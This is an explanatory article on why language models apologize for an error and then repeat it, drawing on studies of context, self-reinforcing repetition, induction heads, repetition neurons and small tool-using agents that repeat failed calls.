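# Why language models apologize for an error and then repeat it

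## What the loop is and what a model reads when it is corrected

An apologize-then-repeat loop is a series of turns in which a language model accepts a correction and then repeats the error. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer by continuing a text, so the loop is hard to understand without knowing what that text contains.

Suppose a user asks for Python code that loads a table and leaves out the empty rows. The model writes `load_table("sales.csv", skip_blank=True)`. The user replies that `load_table` has no argument called `skip_blank`. The model apologizes, agrees that the argument does not exist and offers a corrected version. The new code has tidier comments and a better variable name, but it still passes `skip_blank=True` to `load_table`.

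Real models make this kind of mistake. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) lists nonexistent function parameters among the "library hallucinations" of code-writing models, along with invented libraries and functions. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests models on successive versions of software libraries, has a separate category for parameters that appear in no observed version of the function.

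A failed correction can be part of a loop only if the model repeats its old error. If the model in the example had replaced `skip_blank` with `drop_empty`, which is also fictitious, it would have made a new error. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) sorts the answers models give after a user questions them into correct answers, new errors and old errors. New errors can be common. With one of the study's three ways of questioning an answer, Claude's correction rate fell to 13 percent while new errors rose to 38.6 percent.

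### The transcript as input

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Mistral AI's guide *Tokenization basics* gives an example in which the model receives "Hello, how are you" and predicts a question mark, and the sequence with its question mark becomes the next input. No step changes a token that is already there.

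A chat works the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, software turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show who is speaking. It usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model normally keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI also describes its text requests as independent and stateless. Developers can link a new request to stored earlier ones, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

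A model's context is all the text it reads before writing its next reply. In the example, the context for the second attempt holds the user's request, the first answer with `skip_blank=True` in it, and the user's objection. The error stays in the context after the user objects. The argument's name also appears in the objection and may appear in the apology, which the model writes before the code. By the time the model reaches the line it needs to correct, `skip_blank` may be in the context three times, once in code presented as working and twice as something to avoid.

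Old material of this kind often turns up in wrong answers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested ten models on tasks in actions, code, databases and mathematics, and examined the cases that a model solved in their original form but failed when the conversation included a change of mind. When the conversation contained a rejected proposal, 446 of 748 such errors (60 percent) included the rejected content. When a new requirement replaced the original one, 201 of 649 errors (31 percent) included the old requirement. The checks covered explanations and code comments as well as the answer itself, so they would also count a reply that mentioned the old value only to dismiss it. The counts therefore show how often old material reappears in wrong answers, but not that it caused the errors.

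Not everything always stays in the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory" in which earlier turns remain complete, but notes that chat applications can drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive, and that software can summarize the early part of a long conversation. Some models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context depends on the model and the settings, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. A wrong answer from the previous turn is usually too recent to be removed in these ways.

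Attention is the part of the network that lets earlier text affect the next token. For each new token, the network assigns weights to the earlier positions in the context and draws information from them in proportion. In principle, it can do this however far back those positions are. When the model has written `load_table("sales.csv",` for the second time, attention can reach the place where `skip_blank` followed those same characters. Some attention heads, called induction heads, are especially sensitive to this kind of match. Attention can also reach the user's statement that the argument does not exist, but the design does not guarantee that this statement will outweigh the earlier code.

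A model that reads its own output can also mistake its own choices for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and offers cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. The paper traces such failures to a mistake in inference and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is, so in its training data the chosen box always holds the prize. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, and picks either box with probability 1/2. If it treats its own choice like any other observed text, it will now predict a prize with probability 1, when the right figure is still 1/2. The paper's solution is to treat the choice as an intervention,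 which carries no information about where the prize was beforehand.

The example is fairly similar to the two-box problem. Most published code calls functions with arguments that exist, so an earlier line containing `skip_blank` looks like evidence that the argument is real. But the two-box problem is theoretical, and the delusion in it arises before any feedback. In the example, the user has flatly denied that the argument exists, and the effect of that denial has to be measured.

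### Decoding, log-probability and nats

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the rule for choosing among them affects how often an error is repeated. Suppose that, at the point where the argument belongs, the model gives the token `skip` a probability of 0.5 and a closing bracket, which would be correct, 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so it always writes `skip`. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it writes `skip` about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

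Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), a model should give the same answer when its context is unchanged. The experiment in *From Architecture to Output* (2026) asked a model a question again without the earlier answer in its context, and reworded the question because the original wording would have produced the original answer.

With sampling, chance plays a larger role in whether an error repeats. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats separate requests, each in a fresh context, as independent draws from a fixed distribution. On that assumption, an error with a probability of 0.8 per attempt will appear three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that something in the conversation is causing it. The assumption also doesn't hold within a single conversation, because each attempt changes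 the context for the next.

To detect smaller shifts, researchers look at the probabilities themselves. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and such products quickly become tiny. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, measured in nats. If `skip_blank` consists of `skip`, with probability 0.5, and then `_blank`, with probability 0.2, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 nats. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so it would raise the probability of `skip_blank` from 0.10 to 0.27, and a second nat would raise it to 0.74.

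Some studies divide the change in log-probability by the number of tokens in the string. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compares the log-probability of a failed action before and after a record of the failure enters the context. A difference of 1.03 nats per token changes the probability by a factor of 2.8 per token, or nearly eight for a two-token string.

### Four explanations

Four explanations for the second `skip_blank` are worth separating, and more than one of them can hold in the same conversation.

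- Copying: the earlier answer is in the context, and its presence there makes the same string more probable. Had the first attempt contained a different wrong argument, the second would tend towards that one.
- Re-derivation: the same request and the same weights (the numbers that training fixed in the network) lead to the same wrong answer again. The error would come back even if the first attempt had vanished from the context.
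- Inferred role: the context shows an assistant that makes mistakes, and the model continues the text as that kind of assistant. Errors of other sorts should then become more likely too, along with the repeated one.
- A pursued goal: the model is steering towards some outcome that the wrong argument serves, and the apology leaves that aim untouched. What it writes should then depend on whether the argument still serves the outcome.

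Copying, re-derivation and inferred role can each arise in a system that only continues text, so they don't require the model to have a goal, though they don't rule one out.

Studies in which models had no earlier answer to copy support re-derivation. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) describes work by Joe Spracklen and his colleagues, who took 500 prompts that had led models to name nonexistent software packages and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented packages, 43 percent came back in every run. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers from five newer models made by four companies, with one answer per model to each prompt, and found 104 invented package names that all five produced. The models cannot have copied those names from one another's conversations.

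Some errors are much more firmly fixed than others. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, distinguish "stubborn" hallucinations, where repeated sampling keeps yielding the same false statement, from transient ones, where the answers vary. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly describes persistent errors, which a model makes however the prompt is worded. `skip_blank` would be a natural candidate for re-derivation if it were a stubborn error rather than a transient one. However, these studies measured how errors recur when someone asks again, without the information a user adds by objecting.

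The idea of an inferred role draws on a broader account of what assistants are. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that this still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the earlier conversation helps determine which one appears. In their example, a prompt is packed with dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model treats these as overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The account could easily be extended to bungled code, but that would need its own evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) hypothesize, without invoking characters, that a history full of errors makes further errors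 more likely because training rewards predicting the likely next token.

The model might also be pursuing a goal. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the character it simulates. A transcript of the `skip_blank` exchange could not settle this, because all four explanations lead to the same lines of code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Measurements of a network's internals can show that a mechanism exists. For example, they can show that certain attention heads make the model more likely to output whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Such measurements alone do not establish how much the mechanism contributed to a particular wrong answer.

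Editing a conversation's history can show whether an earlier error causes a later one. This is possible because the assistant's past messages are ordinary text in the request, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write those messages themselves. An experimenter can replace `skip_blank` in the first answer with a valid argument, keep everything else the same, and see whether the second answer changes. Sinha and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they gave models artificial histories with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at the same later turn.

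Logs of real conversations can show how often a problem occurs, at least among the people whose conversations were collected. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) drew on two such collections, WildChat and ShareLM. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a distance measure from its UMAP code in the t-SNE code, where it was a bug. We couldn't tell why from the log alone. The researchers also edited the history by removing the model's previous reply from the context, and the code generated without it was correct.

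In *Strange Habits of LLMs* (2026), a developer describes ChatGPT making a mistake, admitting it and making it again, five times within one reply. The developer attributes this to habits from training and the build-up of wrong tokens in the context. Both explanations are plausible. A single reply is enough to show that the loop can happen, but not to distinguish between them.

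## How earlier text raises the probability of its own repetition

To test whether an earlier answer makes its own repetition more likely, researchers put a piece of text in the context and measure the probability that the model assigns to the same text coming next. Then they add another copy and measure again. They measure probabilities because a log shows only what the model wrote, not how likely it was to write something else.

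The method goes back to *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which studied why language models so often got stuck on a single sentence. One model, continuing an article about a lunar crater under greedy decoding, wrote that the crater lay on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over. People almost never do this. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, about 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before.

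### Scoring the next copy

In one example, Xu and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to "oranges" after "I love" with the probability it gives after "I love oranges. I love", where the context already holds one complete copy of the sentence. They did the same for 3,000 test sentences, a third of them from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times and measured the probability of every token in every copy. Their model had 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

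They used three metrics:

- TP, the average token probability, is the mean probability of the tokens in the nth copy. For a sentence of L tokens, TPₙ = (1/L) × Σ P(token l of copy n | all the text before it).
- IP, the rate of increased probability, is the share of tokens that are more probable in the nth copy than they were when the sentence first appeared.
- WR, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are now also the model's top choice. Greedy decoding would write these tokens.

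In an invented example, the four tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 the first time, and 0.3, 0.6, 0.06 and 0.84 in the next copy. TP, the average over tokens, rises from 0.20 to 0.45. Three of the four probabilities increase, so IP is 75 percent. If some other word has a probability of 0.4 at the first position, only the second and fourth tokens are winners, and WR is 50 percent. TP can be high while the whole sentence remains unlikely. Here the probability of the full second copy is the product of its four values, about 0.9 percent.

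After a single copy, IP was above 90 percent for all three kinds of sentence. All three metrics rose with further copies, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect. They suggested that the model had learned a shortcut, which is to copy what came next when the last few words match something earlier in the context.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast such an effect can build. Suppose a model has a 6 percent chance of writing a certain phrase, and each copy in the context triples the odds. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so 6 percent corresponds to 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. Tripling gives odds of 0.191, which convert back to a probability of 0.191/1.191, or 16 percent. The table continues the calculation and adds a second phrase that starts at 30 percent.

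| Copies in the context | Phrase starting at 6% | Phrase starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 56% |
| 2 | 36% | 79% |
| 3 | 63% | 92% |
| 4 | 84% | 97% |

Greedy decoding would be certain to choose the second phrase after one copy, since nothing else could be more probable. For the first phrase, that certainty requires three copies, although greedy decoding could choose it sooner if every alternative were less probable.

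Xu and colleagues found a similar difference in real measurements. When they sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the likelier groups rose to higher TP and WR. The toy calculation suggests that this is partly arithmetic, because the same tripling takes a likely phrase past 50 percent sooner. But arithmetic can't explain all of it. Constant tripling would eventually bring both phrases near 100 percent, whereas the real groups reached different levels.

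A model's own error is usually text that its weights already made likely, and a copy in the context has the most effect on such text. The model wrote `skip_blank` the first time for this reason. Deriving the name again and copying it from the context can therefore combine to make the model more likely to repeat the error.

The measurements mostly concern how a repetition continues once it has begun. Xu and colleagues measured the probability of "oranges" when the words "I love" were already in place. After a correction in a chat, the task itself often requires the model to write `load_table("sales.csv",` again, so the repetition can begin even without copying. Unlike in such a chat, nobody in the experiment objects to the repeated sentence. Gumaan's measurements do include a record that the action failed.

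### One shared token is enough

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, extended the experiment to two families of larger models, OPT (up to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (up to 65 billion). In the smallest LLaMA model, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a test sentence greatly increased its probability in every model. Even strings of random tokens reached a probability of nearly 1, although they had gained much less in the smaller model that Xu and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues thought the size of the models and of their training data might explain the difference.

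They then tested how much of a sentence has to recur by keeping some tokens and replacing the others at random each time, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Even a single shared token became more probable with repetition. When two tokens were shared, the first made the second more probable each time they appeared together. A handful of repetitions raised the second token's probability from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The size of the gap made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models.

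When a user objects that `load_table` has no argument called `skip_blank`, the objection puts the two names together again, and so does an apology that repeats them. Judging only by the result for separated tokens, which comes from random strings, each mention should strengthen the link between the names, so correcting a model could reinforce its error. But random strings contain no denials, and a model that has learned English has plenty of reason to take the words "has no argument called" into account.

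Reinforcement can also be useful. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the context, which is called in-context learning. Yan and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. They hid the content of the questions and options in the examples, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they changed the option labels and the word "Answer:", the model became much less likely to do so. It had learned what an answer should look like from the repeated formatting.

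The same links can lead a model to the wrong answer. In one example, the task was to judge whether a sentence was positive, and the demonstrations repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True". The model then answered "True" for a sentence about revenue falling by 5 percent. When the researchers rearranged the answers in other demonstrations to create new links, the models leaned towards those answers too.

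### Why training produces the effect

People rarely repeat whole sentences, but they often repeat single words, and a model trained on their writing may learn to repeat sentences from this. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. An article about a crater, for example, uses the word "crater" many times. A model that learns this pattern will predict its training text better, and Yan and colleagues inferred that models extend the pattern to longer phrases and more distant connections.

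Researchers disagree about how much of the repetition is caused by the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes the two sides in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Li and colleagues (2023) made the main case that the training text is responsible. They sorted training data by how repetitive it was, trained copies of GPT-2 on the different portions, and found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and in the output. To test whether the data caused the repetition, they also weakened attention to repeated words during training. The rival account attributes repetition to copying mechanisms inside the trained network.

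Vera Zúñiga also compared 17 existing models. Starting from each of 96 random pairs of tokens, he repeatedly generated the model's most probable next token, keeping only the last two tokens as context, and counted how many starts ended with one token repeating forever. The share was 43 percent for Pythia-160m and 5 percent for GPT-Neo-125m, which is similar in size and was trained on the same collection of text. Something other than size and training text must explain the gap, but he could not identify it. We probably can't learn much about conversations from this test, because adding just nine tokens at the start can change the result over most of its range.

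### The circuit, step by step

The mechanism is a pair of attention heads that work in sequence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) traces this account to experiments on two-layer networks by Elhage and others in 2021. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

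In the running example, suppose the closing quotation mark and comma in `"sales.csv",` form a single token, `",`. The circuit would then work as follows.

1. In the first answer, `skip` comes straight after `",`. At the position of `skip`, the previous-token head stores the information that the preceding token was `",`.
2. In the second answer, the model has written as far as `",` and the next token is still open. The induction head compares the current token with the stored marks. It finds a match at the old `skip` and directs its attention there.
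3. The induction head raises the logit of `skip`, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.
4. If the software picks `skip`, this becomes the current token, and the same process promotes `_blank`, then `=`, then `True`.

By the fourth step the circuit has more possible matches, because `_blank` follows `skip` wherever the argument's name appears in the context. The choice of `skip` itself is less clear-cut. In a long program `",` would occur many times with different tokens after it, so a head that matched only one token would promote many different continuations. Feucht and colleagues mention other work on heads that match runs of several tokens, and these heads could pick out the earlier call to `load_table` more precisely.

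The circuit matches tokens, and none of the four steps depends on whether the argument exists, so the circuit would copy a valid argument in the same way.

Researchers find induction heads by giving a model text that it can predict only by matching it to earlier text. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, drew 50 tokens at random and repeated the sequence four times. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one attended to the earlier occurrence of the next token. Knowledge of grammar or facts doesn't help predict a random sequence, so a high score suggests that the head is matching earlier tokens.

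Induction heads appear during training at about the time that a model's prediction error drops sharply. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) notes that many researchers take this timing as evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning in general, but questions whether they underlie all of it.

### Errors that return in new words

A model doesn't always repeat its error word for word. Suppose the second attempt passes `omit_empty=True` instead of `skip_blank=True`. By the definition used so far, this is a new error, but it is based on the same false assumption that `load_table` can drop the empty rows itself. Token matching by an induction head would not explain it.

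Feucht and colleagues found another kind of head that might do this. Concept induction heads copy whole words or names, however they are split into tokens. "Waxwing", for example, may reach the model as `w`, `ax` and `wing`. The researchers gave the model a string of random tokens ending in such a word, then repeated the string so that the model could predict the word. They recorded each head's activity just before the word was due in the repeat and transplanted it into a context with no earlier match. For some heads, this made the second piece, `ax`, more probable even though the first piece had yet to come. The researchers took this as a sign that these heads carried the entire word.

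They then disabled each type of head in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. When the token heads were disabled instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words with either type disabled. Three of the four models showed this pattern clearly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were more mixed.

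With 32 token heads disabled, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. For example, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to write the same loop. In another test, the researchers took the activity of the concept heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted it into a prompt for translating Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

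Concept heads could therefore carry the idea of blank rows from `skip_blank` to `omit_empty`. It is less clear whether they could carry the error itself, because the "concepts" in these experiments are words and named things, while the error is a false assumption about what a function can do. Re-derivation could also produce a reworded error, since a model that starts from the false assumption that `load_table` can filter rows can generate a new plausible argument name each time. Researchers could try to distinguish between these explanations by disabling the concept heads in a conversation like this one and checking whether reworded errors become less common.

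Language models do repeat ideas in other settings. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that keep returning to the same line of thought, and links this to the trial and error in their written reasoning. Methods that look only for repeated strings can miss these loops.

### Disabling neurons and heads

A network's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and whose units are called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. They studied four models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, three English and one Japanese. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts in which it had fallen into a loop, and compared every neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after.

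Hiraoka and Inui identified a small number of "repetition neurons", and in Gemma-2B the leading ones grew more active as the repetition went on. They then set these neurons to zero at the point where a text had originally started repeating. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. They attributed about 30 percent of the problem to these neurons and said they didn't know what caused the rest.

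They also ran the reverse experiment, making the neurons more active in texts without repetition, and repetitive output increased. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks. After the intervention, it finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from earlier in the passage. The neurons seemed to promote copying earlier text, not just choosing easily repeated words. But making randomly chosen neurons more active also produced a good deal of repetition, though less, so some of the effect probably came from disturbing the network.

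Doan and colleagues compared these neurons with induction heads, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model had to distinguish patterned strings such as XHXH from unpatterned ones such as ZEWF, with ten labelled examples in the context. They measured recall, the share of patterned strings that the model labelled correctly.

| What they disabled | Effect on recall for patterned strings |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | fell by 2 to 7 percentage points |
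| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | fell by 38 to 68 points |
| The top 3 percent of induction heads | fell by 53 to 77 points |
| The heads and the last-layer neurons together | fell by over 90 percent on three of five tasks |

The paper proposes that the heads detect a repeated pattern and the neurons then enforce it in the output. The result of disabling both is consistent with this, although disabling both could also do more damage than disabling either one if they contributed independently. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B were also impaired most when both were disabled.

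In ordinary text generation, disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Disabling more of them brought some of the repetition back, and disabling random heads also made a difference. Disabling last-layer neurons cut repetition by up to 40 percent. The model also relies on these parts to learn from examples, however, so removing them would impair that ability. Disabling neurons in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but it did little harm to pattern recognition and lowered translation scores by no more than about a point.

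*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) takes a similar approach with features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can turn up or down. Turning up certain features in three models, including GPT2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, made their answers more repetitive. Features related to names were the most likely to have this effect.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that induction heads can crowd out other influences on the output. It estimates the induction heads' share of all the attention heads' influence on the output, and calls the heads "toxic" when that share reaches 65 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose steeply when the model was repeating a word many times and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions.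 The claim is plausible, but the paper is weak evidence for it because the lead author withdrew it in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined".

### Two ways to produce the same loop

In the neuron experiments, repetition was treated as one phenomenon. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether the same repeated text could have different causes. They gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and had it continue with greedy decoding. The model looped in 82 percent of cases.

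The model then produced each loop in two ways. In the "natural" version, its input was the original text up to the point where the loop began, so it had no complete cycle to copy. In the other version, its input was only the looping passage, presented twice. The output was the same, but the probabilities differed. After natural text, the model assigned the loop a high probability from the first cycle. With the isolated passage, the probability started low and jumped once there were two copies to match.

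Two attention heads promoted the loop in both versions, but after natural text they reached full strength only at the second cycle, once the model's own output had supplied enough repetition to copy. Other heads mattered in only one version. After natural text, many heads each had a small effect, whereas a few accounted for most of the effect when the model was copying the isolated passage. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia showed hints of the same contrast, though the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision.

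This looks rather like re-derivation followed by copying. The model derives the first cycle from the preceding text, and copying heads also help produce the later ones. If something similar happens in a corrected chat, the second `skip_blank` may have both causes. The weights would explain why the error appeared at all, and the earlier answer would make it harder to correct.

The effect of sampling also supports the distinction. Mahaut and Franzon replaced greedy decoding with sampling from the most probable tokens. When the context held several copies of an isolated passage, the model usually kept repeating the same words, even with a wide choice of tokens. After natural text, it often still fell into a loop, but the words in the loop changed. Sampling may therefore be less likely to help a model escape an error once the context contains several copies of it.

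### Heads that suppress copying, and heads that copy errors

Some attention heads work against repetition. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Its example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war". Earlier parts of the network predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

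To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, the researchers removed everything else the head did. What remained preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. Earlier studies had found such heads in narrow tasks, where they consistently favoured the wrong answer. Copy suppression explains why a network would contain them. They make predictions worse when the copied word is right, but improve them across ordinary text.

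A suppression head of this kind could help in the running example by lowering the logit of `skip`. But a prediction that matches something in the context triggers it whether or not the user has objected, so it would also act against the correct name `load_table`. McDougall and colleagues did not establish when suppression switches on or how strong it is. The increases that Xu and Yan measured already include the effect of any suppression.

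Copy suppression also complicates experiments that disable copying heads. Without a copied prediction to suppress, the suppression head becomes less active, so the output changes less than expected. In one task on GPT-2 Small, two suppression heads accounted for 39 percent of the network's compensation for missing copying heads. Disabling a head to measure its normal contribution can therefore give too low an estimate.

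In later work, Mahaut and Franzon found heads in Pythia-1.4b that favoured breaking the loop when the model was repeatedly copying an isolated passage. These heads grew stronger and more numerous with each cycle, but the loop continued. The heads may be a parallel to copy suppression, although Mahaut and Franzon do not make that connection and remain unsure of the heads' role.

In the same year as the GPT-2 study, Halawi and colleagues used the name "false induction heads" for heads that copy wrong labels from the demonstrations in a prompt. Later results from Doan and colleagues suggest that it would be difficult to treat induction heads in general as faulty parts and simply remove them, because models without them also lose much of their ability to learn from correct examples.

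### Which models these findings cover

Researchers have measured these probabilities in models with up to 65 billion parameters, but they have examined the circuits in much smaller ones. They studied copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, repetition neurons in models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters, and concept heads in models of up to 8 billion. Doan and colleagues disabled heads and neurons in models of up to 13 billion. Most of these models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants.

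Further training may greatly affect how much a model loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, and that several instruction-tuned models hardly loop at all. Severe looping returned in reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and reconsideration. Such training may leave a circuit intact while increasing or decreasing its influence on the output.

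None of these studies traced the circuits in a conversation where a user had corrected the model, or in a current frontier model. To test the role of induction heads in such a conversation, researchers could record the exchange about `skip_blank`, disable those heads just before the model writes the argument again, and measure how far the argument's probability falls. They would need access to the inside of the network, which for most frontier models only the developer has.

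## Experiments that record a failure and measure whether it is repeated

A user's objection adds another mention of the error to the context and identifies it as an error. The experiments on repeated sentences included only the repetition. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan used small language model agents to measure both effects together and then separately.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a calendar or a file system. The model writes a tool call, for example `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the call. The harness also controls what goes into the model's context. When a call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and prompt the model to continue. In these experiments, the error message takes the place of the user's correction, and the model makes its next call without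 apologizing.

### Separating the failed call from the error message

Gumaan's main measure is corrective gain, the drop in a failed call's log-probability once the context contains a record of the failure. Let L(before) be the log-probability of the call before the model has tried it, and L(failed) the log-probability of the same call when the context holds the call and its error message. The corrective gain is then

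G = L(before) − L(failed).

G is positive when the record makes the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative when it makes the call more likely, which Gumaan calls feedback inversion.

A negative G could have two sources, because the record contains both the text of the call and a message about it. To separate them, Gumaan built a third context in which the reply to the call is just "Call recorded." This puts the same text in the context without any verdict on it. With L(neutral) for the log-probability in that context, the two parts are:

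- copying term = L(neutral) − L(before), the effect of having the call in the context at all
- meaning term = L(failed) − L(neutral), the further effect of the error message

The copying and meaning terms sum to −G because L(neutral) cancels. For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, the copying term was 21.69 nats and the meaning term was 2.23, so G was −23.92. An error message that discouraged repetition would have a negative meaning term, but that term would have to outweigh the copying term for the record to help overall.

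"Call recorded." may sound like mild approval, which would inflate the copying term. Gumaan checked this by using a success message as the reference instead. The average copying term rose from 14.5 nats to 16.6, so the choice of reference made little difference. The verdict also had little effect, and on average the models were slightly more likely to repeat a call after reading that it had failed than after reading that it had succeeded. Only SmolLM2-135M was clearly more likely to repeat a call after reading that it had succeeded, by about half a nat.

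### Six small models and two kinds of task

Gumaan tested six chat-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a laptop without a graphics processor. The first setting was a simulated office where the models had twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion.

Gumaan took correct tool calls and broke each in one of eight ways, so every model faced identical failures that it had not caused. He misspelled a tool's name, left out an argument, wrote a date in the wrong format or looked up a person who wasn't in the contacts. He also renamed arguments, turning `name` into `contact_name`, which the tool does not accept. This is the same kind of error as `skip_blank`.

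The second setting was program repair. Gumaan took short Python problems from the public collection MBPP and made a single edit to each correct solution, such as reversing a comparison or deleting a `return`. He kept the broken version only if it failed the tests that the original passed. Python generated the error messages. He tested the three smallest models in this setting.

Log-probabilities of whole calls are hard to interpret, so Gumaan added two measures. The repeat probability is the probability of the failed call divided by the total probability of four calls, which are the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones. It leaves out everything else the model could write, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that the model would write the failed call half the time. The greedy repeat rate is the share of cases in which greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call token for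 token.

### Every model moved towards the failed call

For tool calls, G was negative in all six models. It averaged −17.38 nats, or −1.03 per token of the call. The copying term made up 83 percent of the total.

| Model | G per token | Repeat probability, before and after | Greedy repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
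| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 19% |

The average greedy repeat rate of 19 percent describes none of these models well. The three SmolLM2 models produced almost all the repeats, and two of the other three models never repeated a failed call. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest gain per token towards repetition but no greedy repeats.

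These results are compatible because the failed calls started out extremely unlikely. A rise of 17.38 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, but a call that began at one in a trillion would rise only to one in 28,000. Before the failure, greedy decoding would not have produced any of these calls in any of the models.

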